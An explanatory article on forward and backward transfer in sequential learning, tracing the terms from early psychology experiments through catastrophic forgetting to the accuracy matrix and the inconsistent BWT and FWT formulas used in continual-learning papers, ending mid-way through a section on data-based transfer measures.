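# Forward and Backward Transfer in Sequential Learning

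## Learning tasks in sequence and the origin of the terms

When a single learner takes up tasks in order, forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on a later one, and backward transfer is the effect of later tasks on an earlier one. Transfer in either direction is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Machine learning researchers apply the terms mostly to neural networks, but psychologists were measuring both effects in people decades earlier.

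### Tasks, weights and training

In this field, a task is a learning problem with its own data distribution, training set and test set. One example is telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The data distribution is the source of the photographs, and it determines which animals appear, in what light and in what proportions. The training set is a sample from that source with the correct answers attached. The test set is a second sample that the developer holds back from training, and test accuracy is the share of the test set that the system gets right.

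A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the word "cat". The output depends on the network's weights, which are a large number of adjustable values. A loss function measures how far the outputs on the training examples are from the correct answers, and training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021) describes this as movement through the space of possible weights, towards a region where the network classifies most of the training examples correctly.

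Each step normally uses only a small batch of examples. That works well if all the data come from one fixed distribution, so that every batch is a fair sample of everything the network has to handle. Suppose instead that the examples switch from cats and dogs to cows and horses. Every step now lowers the loss on cows and horses, and nothing in the procedure keeps the loss on cats and dogs low. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the usual training algorithms come from work on fixed distributions and typically carry no guarantees when the distribution changes. These algorithms are still the default in most research on continual learning, which is the study of systems that learn from data arriving in sequence, with limited access to earlier data, and have to stay good at the earlier tasks. Companies often avoid the problem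 by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, which is very expensive.

The most familiar sequence has only two tasks. A developer trains a network on a task with plentiful data (pre-training), then continues training it on a second task, usually with far less data (fine-tuning). Someone who fine-tunes a network to read X-rays may not care whether it can still recognise bicycles, but in continual learning, performance on the earlier task matters too.

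### The four cases

Two directions and two signs give four cases.

| | The other task helps | The other task harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward** (an earlier task affects a later one) | A pianist picks up the violin more easily than a beginner does. | A driver used to a manual gearbox stamps on a missing clutch in an automatic car. |
| **Backward** (a later task affects an earlier one) | A student takes up algebra and gets better at arithmetic learned years before. | Someone memorises a new telephone number and can no longer recall the old one. |

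"Backward" refers to the order of the tasks, since learning a later task changes how well the learner can do an earlier one from then on. Forward and backward transfer are separate questions, so knowing whether the piano helped someone learn the violin does not settle whether the violin then helped or harmed their piano playing.

The piano example comes from van de Ven and colleagues, who count both immediately better performance on the other task and easier learning (or relearning) of it as positive transfer. A pianist who has never held a violin may play it as badly as any other beginner but learn it in half the time. So whether we find positive transfer can depend on whether we test the pianist before the first lesson or after a year of lessons.

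### Transfer in psychology

Around 1900 many educators believed that studying Latin or mathematics strengthened the mind's general powers of reasoning and attention. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They measured how well people performed one activity, trained them in a related one, and then measured the first again. In one experiment, subjects practised marking every word on a printed page that contained both an *e* and an *s* until they were much quicker, and they searched for other kinds of words before and after the practice. In another, they guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. Their guesses improved, but only part of the improvement carried over to areas of a different shape, and some people showed no gain there.

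Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice in one activity probably improves another only where the two share identical elements. Thorndike gave the example of addition, which helps with multiplication because multiplying involves adding. The two researchers also wrote that improving one ability may harm another that goes by the same name.

They had no separate control group in these experiments. They compared people with their own earlier performance, and acknowledged that this is sound only if nothing else affects the tests. Simply taking a test for the second time might affect the result. Later experimenters dealt with this by comparing two groups or conditions that differed only in the learning whose effect they wanted to measure. Kliegl and Bäuml (2021), in *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, describe the two designs that became standard.

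In paired-associate learning, participants study word pairs such as *house–rent* and later have to supply the second word when they see the first. Psychologists write such a list as A-B. In the experimental condition, the next list keeps the first words and changes the second ones (*house–lease*, or A-D). In the control condition, it changes both (*earth–round*, or C-D). The experimenter tests recall of the first list to measure the retroactive effect and recall of the second list to measure the proactive effect. People typically recall fewer words on either test in the experimental condition than in the control condition, and psychologists call these losses retroactive and proactive interference, respectively.

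The other design uses whole lists of unrelated words. Everyone learns a target list. The experimental group also learns more lists, after the target list in a retroactive experiment and before it in a proactive one, while the control group spends the same amount of time on an unrelated distracting activity. Matching the time lets the experimenter separate the effect of the extra lists from the forgetting that a longer wait would cause.

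The retroactive effect corresponds to backward transfer in machine learning, and the proactive effect to forward transfer. The match is not exact, because psychologists in the 1940s used plain "transfer" for the effect of earlier learning on how well people *learn* something new, whereas tests of proactive interference measure how much of the new material they *remember* later.

In all these designs transfer is a difference between two measurements. If people recall 60 per cent of a list after learning another one, that figure alone doesn't show whether the other list helped or harmed. The answer depends on what the control group recalled, and a different control can change it. An experiment by B. R. Bugelski from 1942 shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. His subjects learned ten pairs of nonsense syllables, such as *toc–nem*, followed by three more lists. One group's later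 lists kept the first syllables (*toc–rul*), while the control group's changed both (*cos–rul*). Both groups improved slightly but not significantly from list to list, so the repeated syllables looked harmless. When everyone then relearned the original list, the group with the repeated syllables did markedly worse, while the control group went on improving. People who learn several lists also get better at learning lists in general, which can hide the interference between particular pairs.

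### Osgood and the role of similarity

By the 1940s, textbooks held that the more similar two pieces of material are, the more they interfere with each other. The psychologist Charles Osgood pointed out in 1949 that this could not be right as stated, because identical material is the most similar of all, and repeating it is ordinary practice, which helps learning most.

His way out was to treat the similarity of the stimuli (what the learner sees) and the similarity of the responses (what the learner has to do) as separate quantities. He drew three regularities from the experiments then available:

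- If the stimuli change and the responses stay the same, the effect is positive, and it grows as the stimuli become more similar.
- If the stimuli stay the same and the responses change, the effect is negative, and it shrinks as the responses become more similar.
- If both change, the effect is negative, and it grows as the stimuli become more similar.

Osgood combined these in a single surface, with the two similarities as its horizontal dimensions and the size and sign of the effect as its height. On this surface, the effect is zero when the stimuli have nothing in common, whatever the responses are. When the stimuli are identical, the effect is most helpful if the responses are also identical and most harmful if they conflict. Osgood admitted that the part for directly opposed responses was hypothetical. He used the same surface for both directions, so tasks that interfere forwards should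 also interfere backwards.

The weak point was the measurement of similarity. Experimenters mostly relied on their own judgement or on a panel of judges, and the more formal definition available at the time was circular because it defined stimuli as similar if a response transferred between them. Later research has also found cases in which similarity does not determine whether transfer is positive or negative. Kliegl and Bäuml report that when people notice, while studying *house–lease*, that *house* used to go with *rent*, and remember this change at the test, the interference can disappear or even turn into an advantage over the control pairs. Learners who notice and remember the change study the same materials as those who don't, but store them differently.

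### The experiment that named catastrophic interference

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes experiments of this kind that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen ran on a neural network in 1989. They first trained a standard network on the 17 "ones" facts of addition, 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, 2+1 to 2+9 and 1+2 to 9+2, and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five rounds of training on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100 to 20 per cent. After five more rounds it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round the network answered none of the ones correctly. In the first rounds, accuracy fell even on 1+2 and 2+1, which belong to both sets.

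The two sets are a bad match by Osgood's account, because 4+1 and 4+2 look much alike but have different answers. Researchers already knew that new training would disturb old knowledge, but they had not expected so much loss. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one. McCloskey and Cohen found otherwise, and they called the loss catastrophic because it was so much worse than the gradual forgetting that psychologists had measured in people. They tried changing the size of the network and the size of the training steps, and freezing some of the weights, but found no satisfactory solution.

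Van de Ven and colleagues note that the same network can learn both tasks if the training mixes their examples. The network therefore loses the first task because of the order of the data, not because it is too small to hold both.

How much damage there is depends on the test as well. The early studies counted an old answer as lost if any part of the network's output was too far off. Two other researchers, Hetherington and Seidenberg, measured instead how long the network needed to relearn the old material, and showed that a network with no correct answers left could often recover them very quickly. On the first measure it had forgotten everything, and on the second it had kept a good deal. (Later work found that not all such forgetting is this shallow.)

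Whether two tasks help or harm each other also depends on the network's design, so claims about transfer should specify the learner. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* reruns the addition experiment with a network whose structure allows it to learn the actual procedure for adding binary numbers. This network showed no catastrophic forgetting, and its answers to sums it had not been trained on improved as training continued.

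Catastrophic forgetting is an extreme form of a more general problem, the stability-plasticity dilemma. A learner has to be plastic enough to take in new material and stable enough to keep the old, and changes that improve one often worsen the other. An average score can hide this trade-off completely. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that scores 0 per cent on its first task and 100 per cent on its second, and a rigid one that scores the reverse. Both average 50 per cent. Researchers measure forward and backward transfer separately largely to distinguish such cases.

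### Three settings for a sequence of tasks

Even with the tasks, the network and the order all fixed, a transfer score depends on what the test supplies along with each example. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings. In task-incremental learning, the learner always has the information which task an example belongs to. In domain-incremental learning, it lacks that information but does not need it, because every task has the same set of possible answers. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, and the learner has to choose among all the classes from all the tasks, which means working out the task as well. (Partly for this reason they find the word "task" ambiguous, and prefer "context" for one stage of the sequence.)

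They used the same sequence in all three settings: images of handwritten digits, split into five pairs of digits that the network learns one after another. The table gives the final accuracy over all five pairs for plain training in sequence, for elastic weight consolidation (EWC, a method that discourages changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks), and for training on all the digits at once.

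| Setting | What the network has to decide | Plain sequence | EWC | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which digit of a known pair is it? | 84.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is it the first or the second digit of its pair, with the pair unknown? | 60.1% | 63.0% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | 19.9% | 20.6% | 98.2% |

EWC appears to prevent nearly all forgetting in the first row and none in the last. The 20 per cent in the last row is about what a network would score if it recognised the two most recent digits and got the other eight wrong. In the middle row, random guessing would score 50 per cent.

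The high scores in the first row also need careful interpretation. When the learner always has the task's identity, a developer can train a small separate network for each task, so later learning can't disturb earlier learning. Van de Ven and colleagues tried this with the same total number of weights and reached 99.6 per cent, slightly more than EWC. Separate networks allow neither forgetting nor transfer, so a method for the task-incremental setting must produce some positive transfer to improve on them.

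## The accuracy matrix and the standard formulas

Forward and backward transfer are differences between test scores, so measuring them requires testing the network on every task several times. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) set out a schedule for those tests and three scores to calculate from the results. They pointed out that most earlier studies had reported only the average performance over all tasks. Later researchers kept the names of the scores, but many changed the formulas.

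### Filling in the matrix

The developer first tests the untrained network on all T tasks to get baseline scores. The developer then trains the network on task 1 and tests it on every task again, including those it has not been trained on yet. These results form the first row of the accuracy matrix. Training on task 2 and testing on every task again gives the second row, and so on until the matrix has T rows and T columns. The entry R(i,j) is the test accuracy on task j after training on task i has ended.

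As an example, take three tasks with two possible answers each, so that an untrained network scores 0.50 on all of them.

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After training on task 1 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.93 | **0.88** | 0.65 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 | **0.92** |

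The diagonal (in bold) holds the accuracy on each task right after the network has trained on it. Entries below the diagonal show accuracy on earlier tasks, and entries above it show accuracy on tasks the network has not yet trained on. Each column shows how accuracy on one task changes over time. Accuracy on task 1 is 0.90 after its own training, rises to 0.93 after task 2 and drops to 0.70 after task 3. Accuracy on task 3 rises from 0.50 to 0.65 before the network has trained on it.

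Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest running more than one round of tests per task, in the extreme case one after every training example, which turns each column into a learning curve.

### Average accuracy, BWT and FWT

Average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the last row:

ACC = [R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)] / T

In the example this is (0.70 + 0.90 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.84.

Backward transfer (BWT) compares the last row with the diagonal. For each task except the last, it takes the final accuracy, subtracts the accuracy right after training on that task, and averages the differences:

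BWT = {[R(T,1) − R(1,1)] + … + [R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1)]} / (T − 1)

Task 1 contributes 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20 and task 2 contributes 0.90 − 0.88 = +0.02, so BWT is −0.09. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call a large negative value catastrophic forgetting.

Forward transfer (FWT) uses the entries just above the diagonal, which give the accuracy on each task immediately before training on it. From each of them the formula subtracts b(j), the untrained network's accuracy on the same task:

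FWT = {[R(1,2) − b(2)] + … + [R(T−1,T) − b(T)]} / (T − 1)

Task 2 contributes 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 and task 3 contributes 0.65 − 0.50 = +0.15, so FWT, their average, is +0.125. This is zero-shot forward transfer because the network has not yet trained on either task when its accuracy on that task is measured.

FWT compares the network with an untrained one, while BWT compares it with its own earlier state. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato describe both as the influence of learning one task on another, but the formulas measure the combined effect of everything the network learned between the two tests. In the example, learning task 2 raised accuracy on task 1 by 0.03 and learning task 3 then lowered it by 0.23, but BWT includes only the total change of -0.20.

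A network that never learns has a BWT and an FWT of zero, so neither score means much without ACC. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use them mainly to choose between models with similar ACC, preferring the one with the larger BWT and FWT.

### The 2017 experiments

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato applied their scores to three benchmarks of 20 tasks each. The network made only one pass through each task's training data.

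- **Permutations:** Each task consists of handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled, and every task has its own fixed shuffle. There are 1,000 training examples per task.
- **Rotations:** Each task has the digits turned by a fixed angle between 0 and 180 degrees, again with 1,000 examples.
- **CIFAR-100:** Each task adds five new classes of object from a collection of small photographs, with 2,500 examples. The network has a separate output layer for each task.

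Their own method, GEM, stores some examples of earlier tasks and avoids weight changes that would raise the loss on them. They compared it with five other methods. The simplest was a single network with no protection against forgetting. Another used an independent small network for each task, and a "multimodal" network had a separate input layer for each task but shared the rest of its weights. The other two were EWC and iCaRL. Like GEM, iCaRL stores old examples, and it classifies new images by comparing them with those examples.

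| Method | Permutations BWT | Permutations FWT | Rotations BWT | Rotations FWT | CIFAR-100 BWT | CIFAR-100 FWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.198 | +0.009 | −0.090 | +0.425 | −0.123 | −0.001 |
| Independent networks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multimodal | −0.028 | +0.006 | −0.024 | +0.018 | – | – |
| EWC | −0.165 | +0.005 | −0.205 | +0.552 | −0.080 | −0.008 |
| iCaRL | – | – | – | – | −0.083 | 0 |
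| GEM | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.005 | +0.665 | +0.004 | −0.008 |

GEM also had the highest average accuracy on every benchmark: 0.83, 0.86 and 0.68, against 0.76, 0.76 and 0.55 for the best rival. (The printed transfer scores are slightly too small. The complete matrices show that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divided by 20, although their formulas divide by 19. With the correct divisor, GEM's FWT on the rotations is 0.70.)

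Only the rotations produced substantial forward transfer. GEM averaged about 0.79 accuracy on a new rotation before training on it, probably because neighbouring tasks had similar angles. After the first task, its accuracy was 0.64 on task 2, 0.37 on task 5 and 0.11 on task 10. On the other two benchmarks, FWT could hardly rise above zero. The shuffles make the images of one task unrelated to those of the next, and on CIFAR-100 each new task begins with an untrained output layer, so the network can only guess. The multimodal network had an FWT of 0.018 on the same rotations, compared with 0.665 for GEM, because its input layer for each new task was still untrained.

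The zeros for the independent networks don't rule out transfer between tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used hyperparameter tuning to choose whether each new network started from random weights or as a copy of the previous one, and tuning selected the copy on all three benchmarks. On the permutations, accuracy right after training on each task then rose from 0.18 on the first task to 0.57 on the last. Later tasks apparently gained a great deal from earlier ones, but only once training on the later tasks had begun, and FWT is measured just before then.

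BWT depends heavily on how well the network first learned each task. After one pass over the data on the rotations, the single network had reached an accuracy of only 0.28 on the first task, while EWC had reached 0.54. The single network therefore had less accuracy to lose, and its BWT was −0.090, against −0.205 for EWC. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato repeated the experiment with five passes over each task, the order reversed, with a BWT of −0.40 for the single network and −0.11 for EWC.

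GEM's small positive scores also call for caution. On the permutations, its accuracy on task 1 rose from 0.73 to 0.82 while it trained on task 2, whose pixels are shuffled in an unrelated order. GEM had room to store 5,120 examples, or 256 per task, and its updates can lower the loss on stored examples as well as keep it from rising. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra practice on task 1 rather than from learning task 2. BWT can't separate the two because it has no control condition, a weakness it shares with Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments.

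### Using the whole matrix

The 2017 formulas leave out much of the matrix. BWT uses only the diagonal and the last row. In the example, accuracy on task 1 rose to 0.93 after task 2 and ended at 0.70. If it had fallen to 0.10 after task 2 and then recovered to 0.70, BWT would still be −0.09.

Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, wanted scores that follow the network through the whole sequence. They kept the names and changed all three formulas. Their accuracy score averages the diagonal and everything below it, which gives 0.87 in the example. Their BWT takes every entry below the diagonal and subtracts the diagonal entry of the same column. The example has three such changes:

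- task 1 after task 2: 0.93 − 0.90 = +0.03
- task 1 after task 3: 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20
- task 2 after task 3: 0.90 − 0.88 = +0.02

The average is −0.05, against −0.09 with the 2017 formula for the same network. This version does reflect a temporary collapse in accuracy. If the 0.93 were 0.10, the average would be about −0.33. However, it gives early tasks more weight, because they have more later rows. In a sequence of 20 tasks, the first task supplies 19 of the 190 changes and the nineteenth supplies one. Averaging can also understate losses that come late. Here, the earlier gain of 0.03 on task 1 partly offsets the final loss of 0.20.

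Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also wanted to combine their scores with measures of memory use and computation into a single ranking, which required every score to lie between 0 and 1. BWT can be negative, so they split it into two scores. The remembering score (REM) is 1 minus the absolute value of BWT if BWT is negative, and 1 otherwise. Positive backward transfer (BWT⁺) is BWT if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The example network has a REM of 0.95 and a BWT⁺ of 0.

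The split doesn't quite separate forgetting from improvement, as they intended, because they average the changes before splitting them. Two of the three changes in the example are improvements, yet BWT⁺ is zero. Splitting each change before averaging would give a REM of 0.93 and a BWT⁺ of about 0.02, showing that both forgetting and improvement had occurred. With the published formula, a single run can never have both a REM below 1 and a BWT⁺ above 0.

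Requiring scores to be nonnegative changed FWT even more. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues dropped the baseline and defined FWT as the plain average of all entries above the diagonal. In the example, that is (0.60 + 0.55 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.60, though the network scored 0.50 before any training. When they ran five methods on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes each, all five had an FWT of exactly 0.1000, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes. Subtracting an untrained network's score would have left about zero. The new formula also averages over all later tasks instead of only the next one, which can matter as much as the baseline. In the 2017 rotation experiment, after learning the first task, GEM scored 0.64 on the next task but averaged only 0.22 over all 19 later tasks.

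These definitions spread quickly. The survey *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists BWT⁺ and the raw-average FWT among five "standard metrics". It describes FWT as the positive influence of a task on future tasks, although a raw average is positive even when there is no influence.

### The CLEAR version

*The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) removed the last subtraction. It defines backward transfer as the average accuracy below the diagonal and forward transfer as the average accuracy above it. The benchmark sorts photographs from 2004 to 2014 into ten periods. In every period, the task is to assign a photograph to one of the same 11 classes, such as "computer" or "camera", but the look of the things in the photographs changes.

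| Score for the example network | 2017 formulas | 2018 formulas | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 (last row) | 0.87 (diagonal and below) | 0.90 (diagonal) |
| Backward transfer | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.84 |
| Forward transfer | +0.125 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(Lin and colleagues call the diagonal average "in-domain accuracy" and say that the two earlier papers called it average accuracy, but those papers average different entries.)

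Raw accuracy is useful for someone who wants to know how well this year's model will label next year's photographs, but it doesn't measure how one task affected another. A backward transfer of 0.84 doesn't show that the network lost 20 points on task 1. A method that learns each period better can also score higher on "backward transfer" while gaining less from later periods. In the CLEAR results, EWC scores 76.5 per cent below the diagonal and 76.6 per cent on it, so later training barely changed its accuracy. GDumb, which trains a new network from scratch for each period on a store of old and new examples, scores 68.9 per cent below the diagonal and 66.0 per cent on it. GDumb seems to have improved on the earlier periods, though the comparison is rough because the two averages weight the periods differently. EWC still scores much higher than GDumb on CLEAR's measure of backward transfer.

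Anything else that raises accuracy also raises these scores. When Lin and colleagues replaced their network with a simple classifier on top of features from a network pre-trained on unlabelled photographs, EWC's forward transfer rose from 71.1 to 88.6 per cent on the same sequence of tasks. Subtracting the score of an untrained classifier, about 9 per cent with 11 classes, would not fix this, because it would lower both results by the same amount.

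### What the averages leave out

With any of the formulas, the average over tasks can differ greatly from the change on each task. In the example, the average loss of 9 points comes from one task that lost 20 points and another that gained 2.

GEM forgot some earlier tasks on both CIFAR-100 and the rotations, even though its BWT was slightly positive on each. On CIFAR-100, BWT was +0.004, but the full matrix shows that 13 of the 19 earlier tasks ended with lower accuracy than they had right after training. Tasks 2 and 3 each gained 17.6 points, which outweighed most of the losses. On the rotations, BWT was +0.005, and 10 of the 19 earlier tasks ended lower. (A summary table in the same paper gives +0.05 for one pass over the rotations, about ten times the value calculated from the matrix.)

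An average also hides when accuracy changed and which tasks were involved. If one task in a sequence of 20 lowers accuracy on all the earlier ones, the matrix has a row where many columns drop at once, but BWT would be about the same if every task had lowered accuracy a little. Printing the whole matrix, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did in an appendix, avoids these problems but takes some space.

### The same names in 2026

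Papers from 2026 still use BWT and FWT for quantities that are not directly comparable. The definition of BWT varies less than that of FWT, and mostly in sign. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) defines it as the amount by which earlier tasks get worse, so a lower BWT is better. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) also reverses the subtraction, but calls the result "negative backward transfer". The example network would score +0.09 on that measure, which a reader could mistake for an improvement.

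Even one table can use different formulas for the same score. In *FreeMOCA*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026) use the 2018 formulas to evaluate systems that classify malicious software, and define forgetting as the size of BWT when BWT is negative. The forgetting scores for their own method follow this definition, but those for the competing methods don't. On Windows software, EWC has a BWT of −0.4059 but a forgetting score of 0.4482. On Android software, one competing method has a positive BWT and a forgetting score of 0.0589, although the definition gives zero.

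The same paper shows that a raw FWT can be misleading. In one set of experiments, the classes stay the same while the software changes from month to month or year to year. All six methods have an FWT between 0.88 and 0.92, which Asadi and colleagues describe as "consistently high forward transfer". Without a reference model, however, it is unclear how much of that accuracy comes from training on the sequence of earlier tasks. When each task instead brings new families of malicious software, FWT is practically zero for every method. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) explains that such zeros occur because a network that learns new classes from scratch has not yet formed outputs for future classes. It therefore tests whether the network's internal representations are useful for the new task, and also calls the result FWT, with a subscript.

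Two papers on outlining structures in heart ultrasound images, *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) and *Drift-Conditioned Structural Replay for Continual Cardiac Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026), also report raw averages, but both state that their FWT is absolute performance and not an improvement over an untrained network.

Other papers keep the subtraction but use a different reference model. This is often necessary with pre-trained models, which can already do many tasks before the sequence starts. *DSCA* (2026) subtracts the model's initial accuracy on each task, and *AlphaWiSE* (2026) measures FWT relative to a starting model shared by all the methods. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, do the same with three small language models. One of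 them, Qwen, answered 52 per cent of a set of school science questions correctly before any further training and 66 per cent after training on statements by central banks, a gain of 14 points over the pre-trained model. If the reference model had random weights, much of what Qwen learned in pre-training would have been counted as transfer from the central-bank task.

The printed formula averages the gains on the second and third tasks, but the forward transfer (FWT) score that Paula and colleagues list after the second task covers only the third. For the Llama model, they list −0.066, whereas applying the formula to the reported accuracies gives about +0.03, which reverses the sign.

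The widest differences come from comparing the network with a separate model trained only on the task in question. *Unlocking Positive Transfer in Incrementally Learning Surgical Instruments* (2026) subtracts that model's score from the network's score after training on the new classes. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, subtracts it from the network's score before training. The survey's version compares a model that has not trained on the task with one that has, so it will usually be negative even if earlier tasks helped. Suppose that separately trained models would score 0.90 on tasks 2 and 3 of the example. The one network then has four different values of "FWT":

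| Definition of FWT | Score for the example network |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy on all future tasks | 0.60 |
| Accuracy just before training on a task, minus an untrained network's | +0.125 |
| Accuracy just after training on a task, minus a separately trained model's | 0.00 |
| Accuracy just before training on a task, minus a separately trained model's | −0.275 |

*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* defines FWT in yet another way, as how fast an agent learns the last task compared with learning it from scratch. The standard matrix doesn't show this speed, because each row records accuracy only after training on a task has ended.

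## Forward transfer measured during training

Learning-time forward transfer measures both whether earlier tasks make a new task faster to learn and whether they lead to a better final result. It compares a model trained on the earlier tasks with a reference model that learns the new task without them, either during or after training. The 2017 FWT score can't measure either effect because it uses a test taken just before training on the new task begins.

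*Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) describes what a network learns on a task as the sum of what it learns from the task's data and what its past training contributes. Forward transfer is the contribution of past training for a fixed amount of new data. The accuracy matrix doesn't contain this quantity because none of its entries shows what the network would have learned from the new data alone.

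### Final accuracy against a separate model

The simplest form compares accuracy at the end of training. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, take the network's accuracy right after it has trained on a task and subtract S(j), the accuracy of an independent model trained only on that task:

FWT = {[R(2,2) − S(2)] + … + [R(T,T) − S(T)]} / (T − 1)

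Suppose that in the three-task example, separately trained models score 0.91 on task 2 and 0.90 on task 3. The network scored 0.88 and 0.92 right after training on these tasks, so the differences are −0.03 and +0.02, and FWT, their average, is −0.005. Zero-shot FWT for the same network was +0.125. Earlier tasks gave the network a head start on both later tasks, but almost none of that advantage remained by the end of training.

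On any task, this version's forward contribution, R(j,j) − S(j), and BWT's backward contribution, R(T,j) − R(j,j), add up to R(T,j) − S(j), the final gain or loss compared with a separate model. On task 2 of the example, −0.03 and +0.02 add up to −0.01, which matches the difference between the network's final score of 0.90 and the separate model's 0.91. The zero-shot score has no such relation to the final result.

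Pan and colleagues tested three methods on six image-classification tasks with ten classes each, the first from CIFAR-10 and the rest from CIFAR-100. Their method, FROMP, stores a few examples that are hard to classify and keeps the network's outputs on them stable. EWC and VCL both discourage changes to important weights, and VCL also stored some examples in this experiment.

| Method | Forward transfer (points) | Backward transfer (points) | Final average accuracy |
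|---|---|---|---|
| FROMP | +6.1 | −2.6 | 76.2% |
| VCL with stored examples | +1.8 | −9.2 | 67.4% |
| EWC | +0.2 | −2.3 | 71.6% |
| Separate networks | 0 | 0 | 73.6% |

The zeros in the last row follow from the definitions. Only FROMP gained more from earlier tasks than it later forgot, so it alone ended with a higher score than the separate networks. The forward scores for VCL and EWC are smaller than their uncertainties over five runs, which are 3.1 and 0.9 points respectively. On handwritten digits, FROMP's forward transfer was slightly negative, at −0.07 points when each task was a pair of digits and −1.9 points when each task shuffled the pixels differently. For the pairs of digits, the reported scores imply that separate networks reached about 99.5 per cent, which left almost no room for improvement.

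The formula in *Beyond Static Models* uses the network's accuracy *before* training on the task. Its result equals the zero-shot score minus the accuracy that a separate model gains from its own training. Here the separate models rise from 0.50 to 0.91 and 0.90, an average gain of 0.405, so the formula gives 0.125 − 0.405 = −0.28. The score can be positive only if training on earlier tasks improves accuracy on a task more than training a new model on that task's whole training set does. That could happen if the training set is tiny, but it will be rare. The survey interprets a positive score as evidence of faster adaptation, though the formula doesn't use the network's accuracy during or after training on the new task.

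*Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* defines the baseline as the performance of "an untrained or reference model", so forward transfer in the example could be either +0.125 or −0.28, depending on which model is used.

### Comparing learning curves

Final accuracy doesn't show how quickly the network got there. This matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards and has to collect all its own data. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list five ways to compare an agent's learning curve with that of an agent that starts from scratch. The same measures work for accuracy. Suppose the developer of the three-task example also tests both models during training on task 2:

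| Passes over the training data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that has learned task 1 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Separate model | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

- **Jumpstart**, or head start, is the difference before training: +0.10.
- **Asymptotic performance** is the difference once learning has levelled off: −0.03, if four passes are enough.
- **Total reward** is the area under the curve. Divided by the length of training, it is the average accuracy along the way, about 0.82 against 0.76, a difference of +0.06.
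- **Transfer ratio** is the difference in area divided by the separate model's area: about +0.08.
- **Time to threshold** is the training needed to reach a chosen score. The network reaches 0.80 after one pass and the separate model after two. With a threshold of 0.90, the separate model needs three passes and the network never gets there.

So the same pair of curves shows positive or negative transfer depending on the measure, and even on the threshold. The length of training also matters. If both curves stayed flat after the fourth pass, the separate model would close the gap in area by 0.03 per pass, and the difference would turn negative after about eight more passes. Taylor and Stone therefore recommend the area mainly for tasks with a well-defined duration.

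Taylor and Stone also warn that the transfer ratio depends on where the reward scale starts. If the area under the learning curve is 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, the ratio is 1.0. A bonus that added 500 to both areas would lower the ratio to 0.5, though neither agent had learned differently. They conclude that no single measure is sufficient and suggest reporting several.

Many papers report only one measure of forward transfer. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) defines positive forward transfer as a faster fall in test loss than when training from scratch, and finds it for nearly all pairs of tasks. The main exceptions were two memory tasks, which benefited reliably only from other memory tasks. But a faster fall doesn't guarantee a lower final loss, as the paper's example curves show.

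### Counting the examples saved

Transfer can also be expressed as an amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) pre-trained language models on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on Python code. They also trained models of the same sizes from scratch on different amounts of Python, which showed how much data each size needs to reach a given loss. The effective data transferred is the amount of Python, beyond the amount used for fine-tuning, that a model trained from scratch would need to match the fine-tuned one.

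In their worked example, a model with 40 million weights trains on 300,000 characters of Python after pre-training. A model without pre-training would need roughly 1,000 times as much. As long as Python data are scarce, a simple formula fits the results well:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

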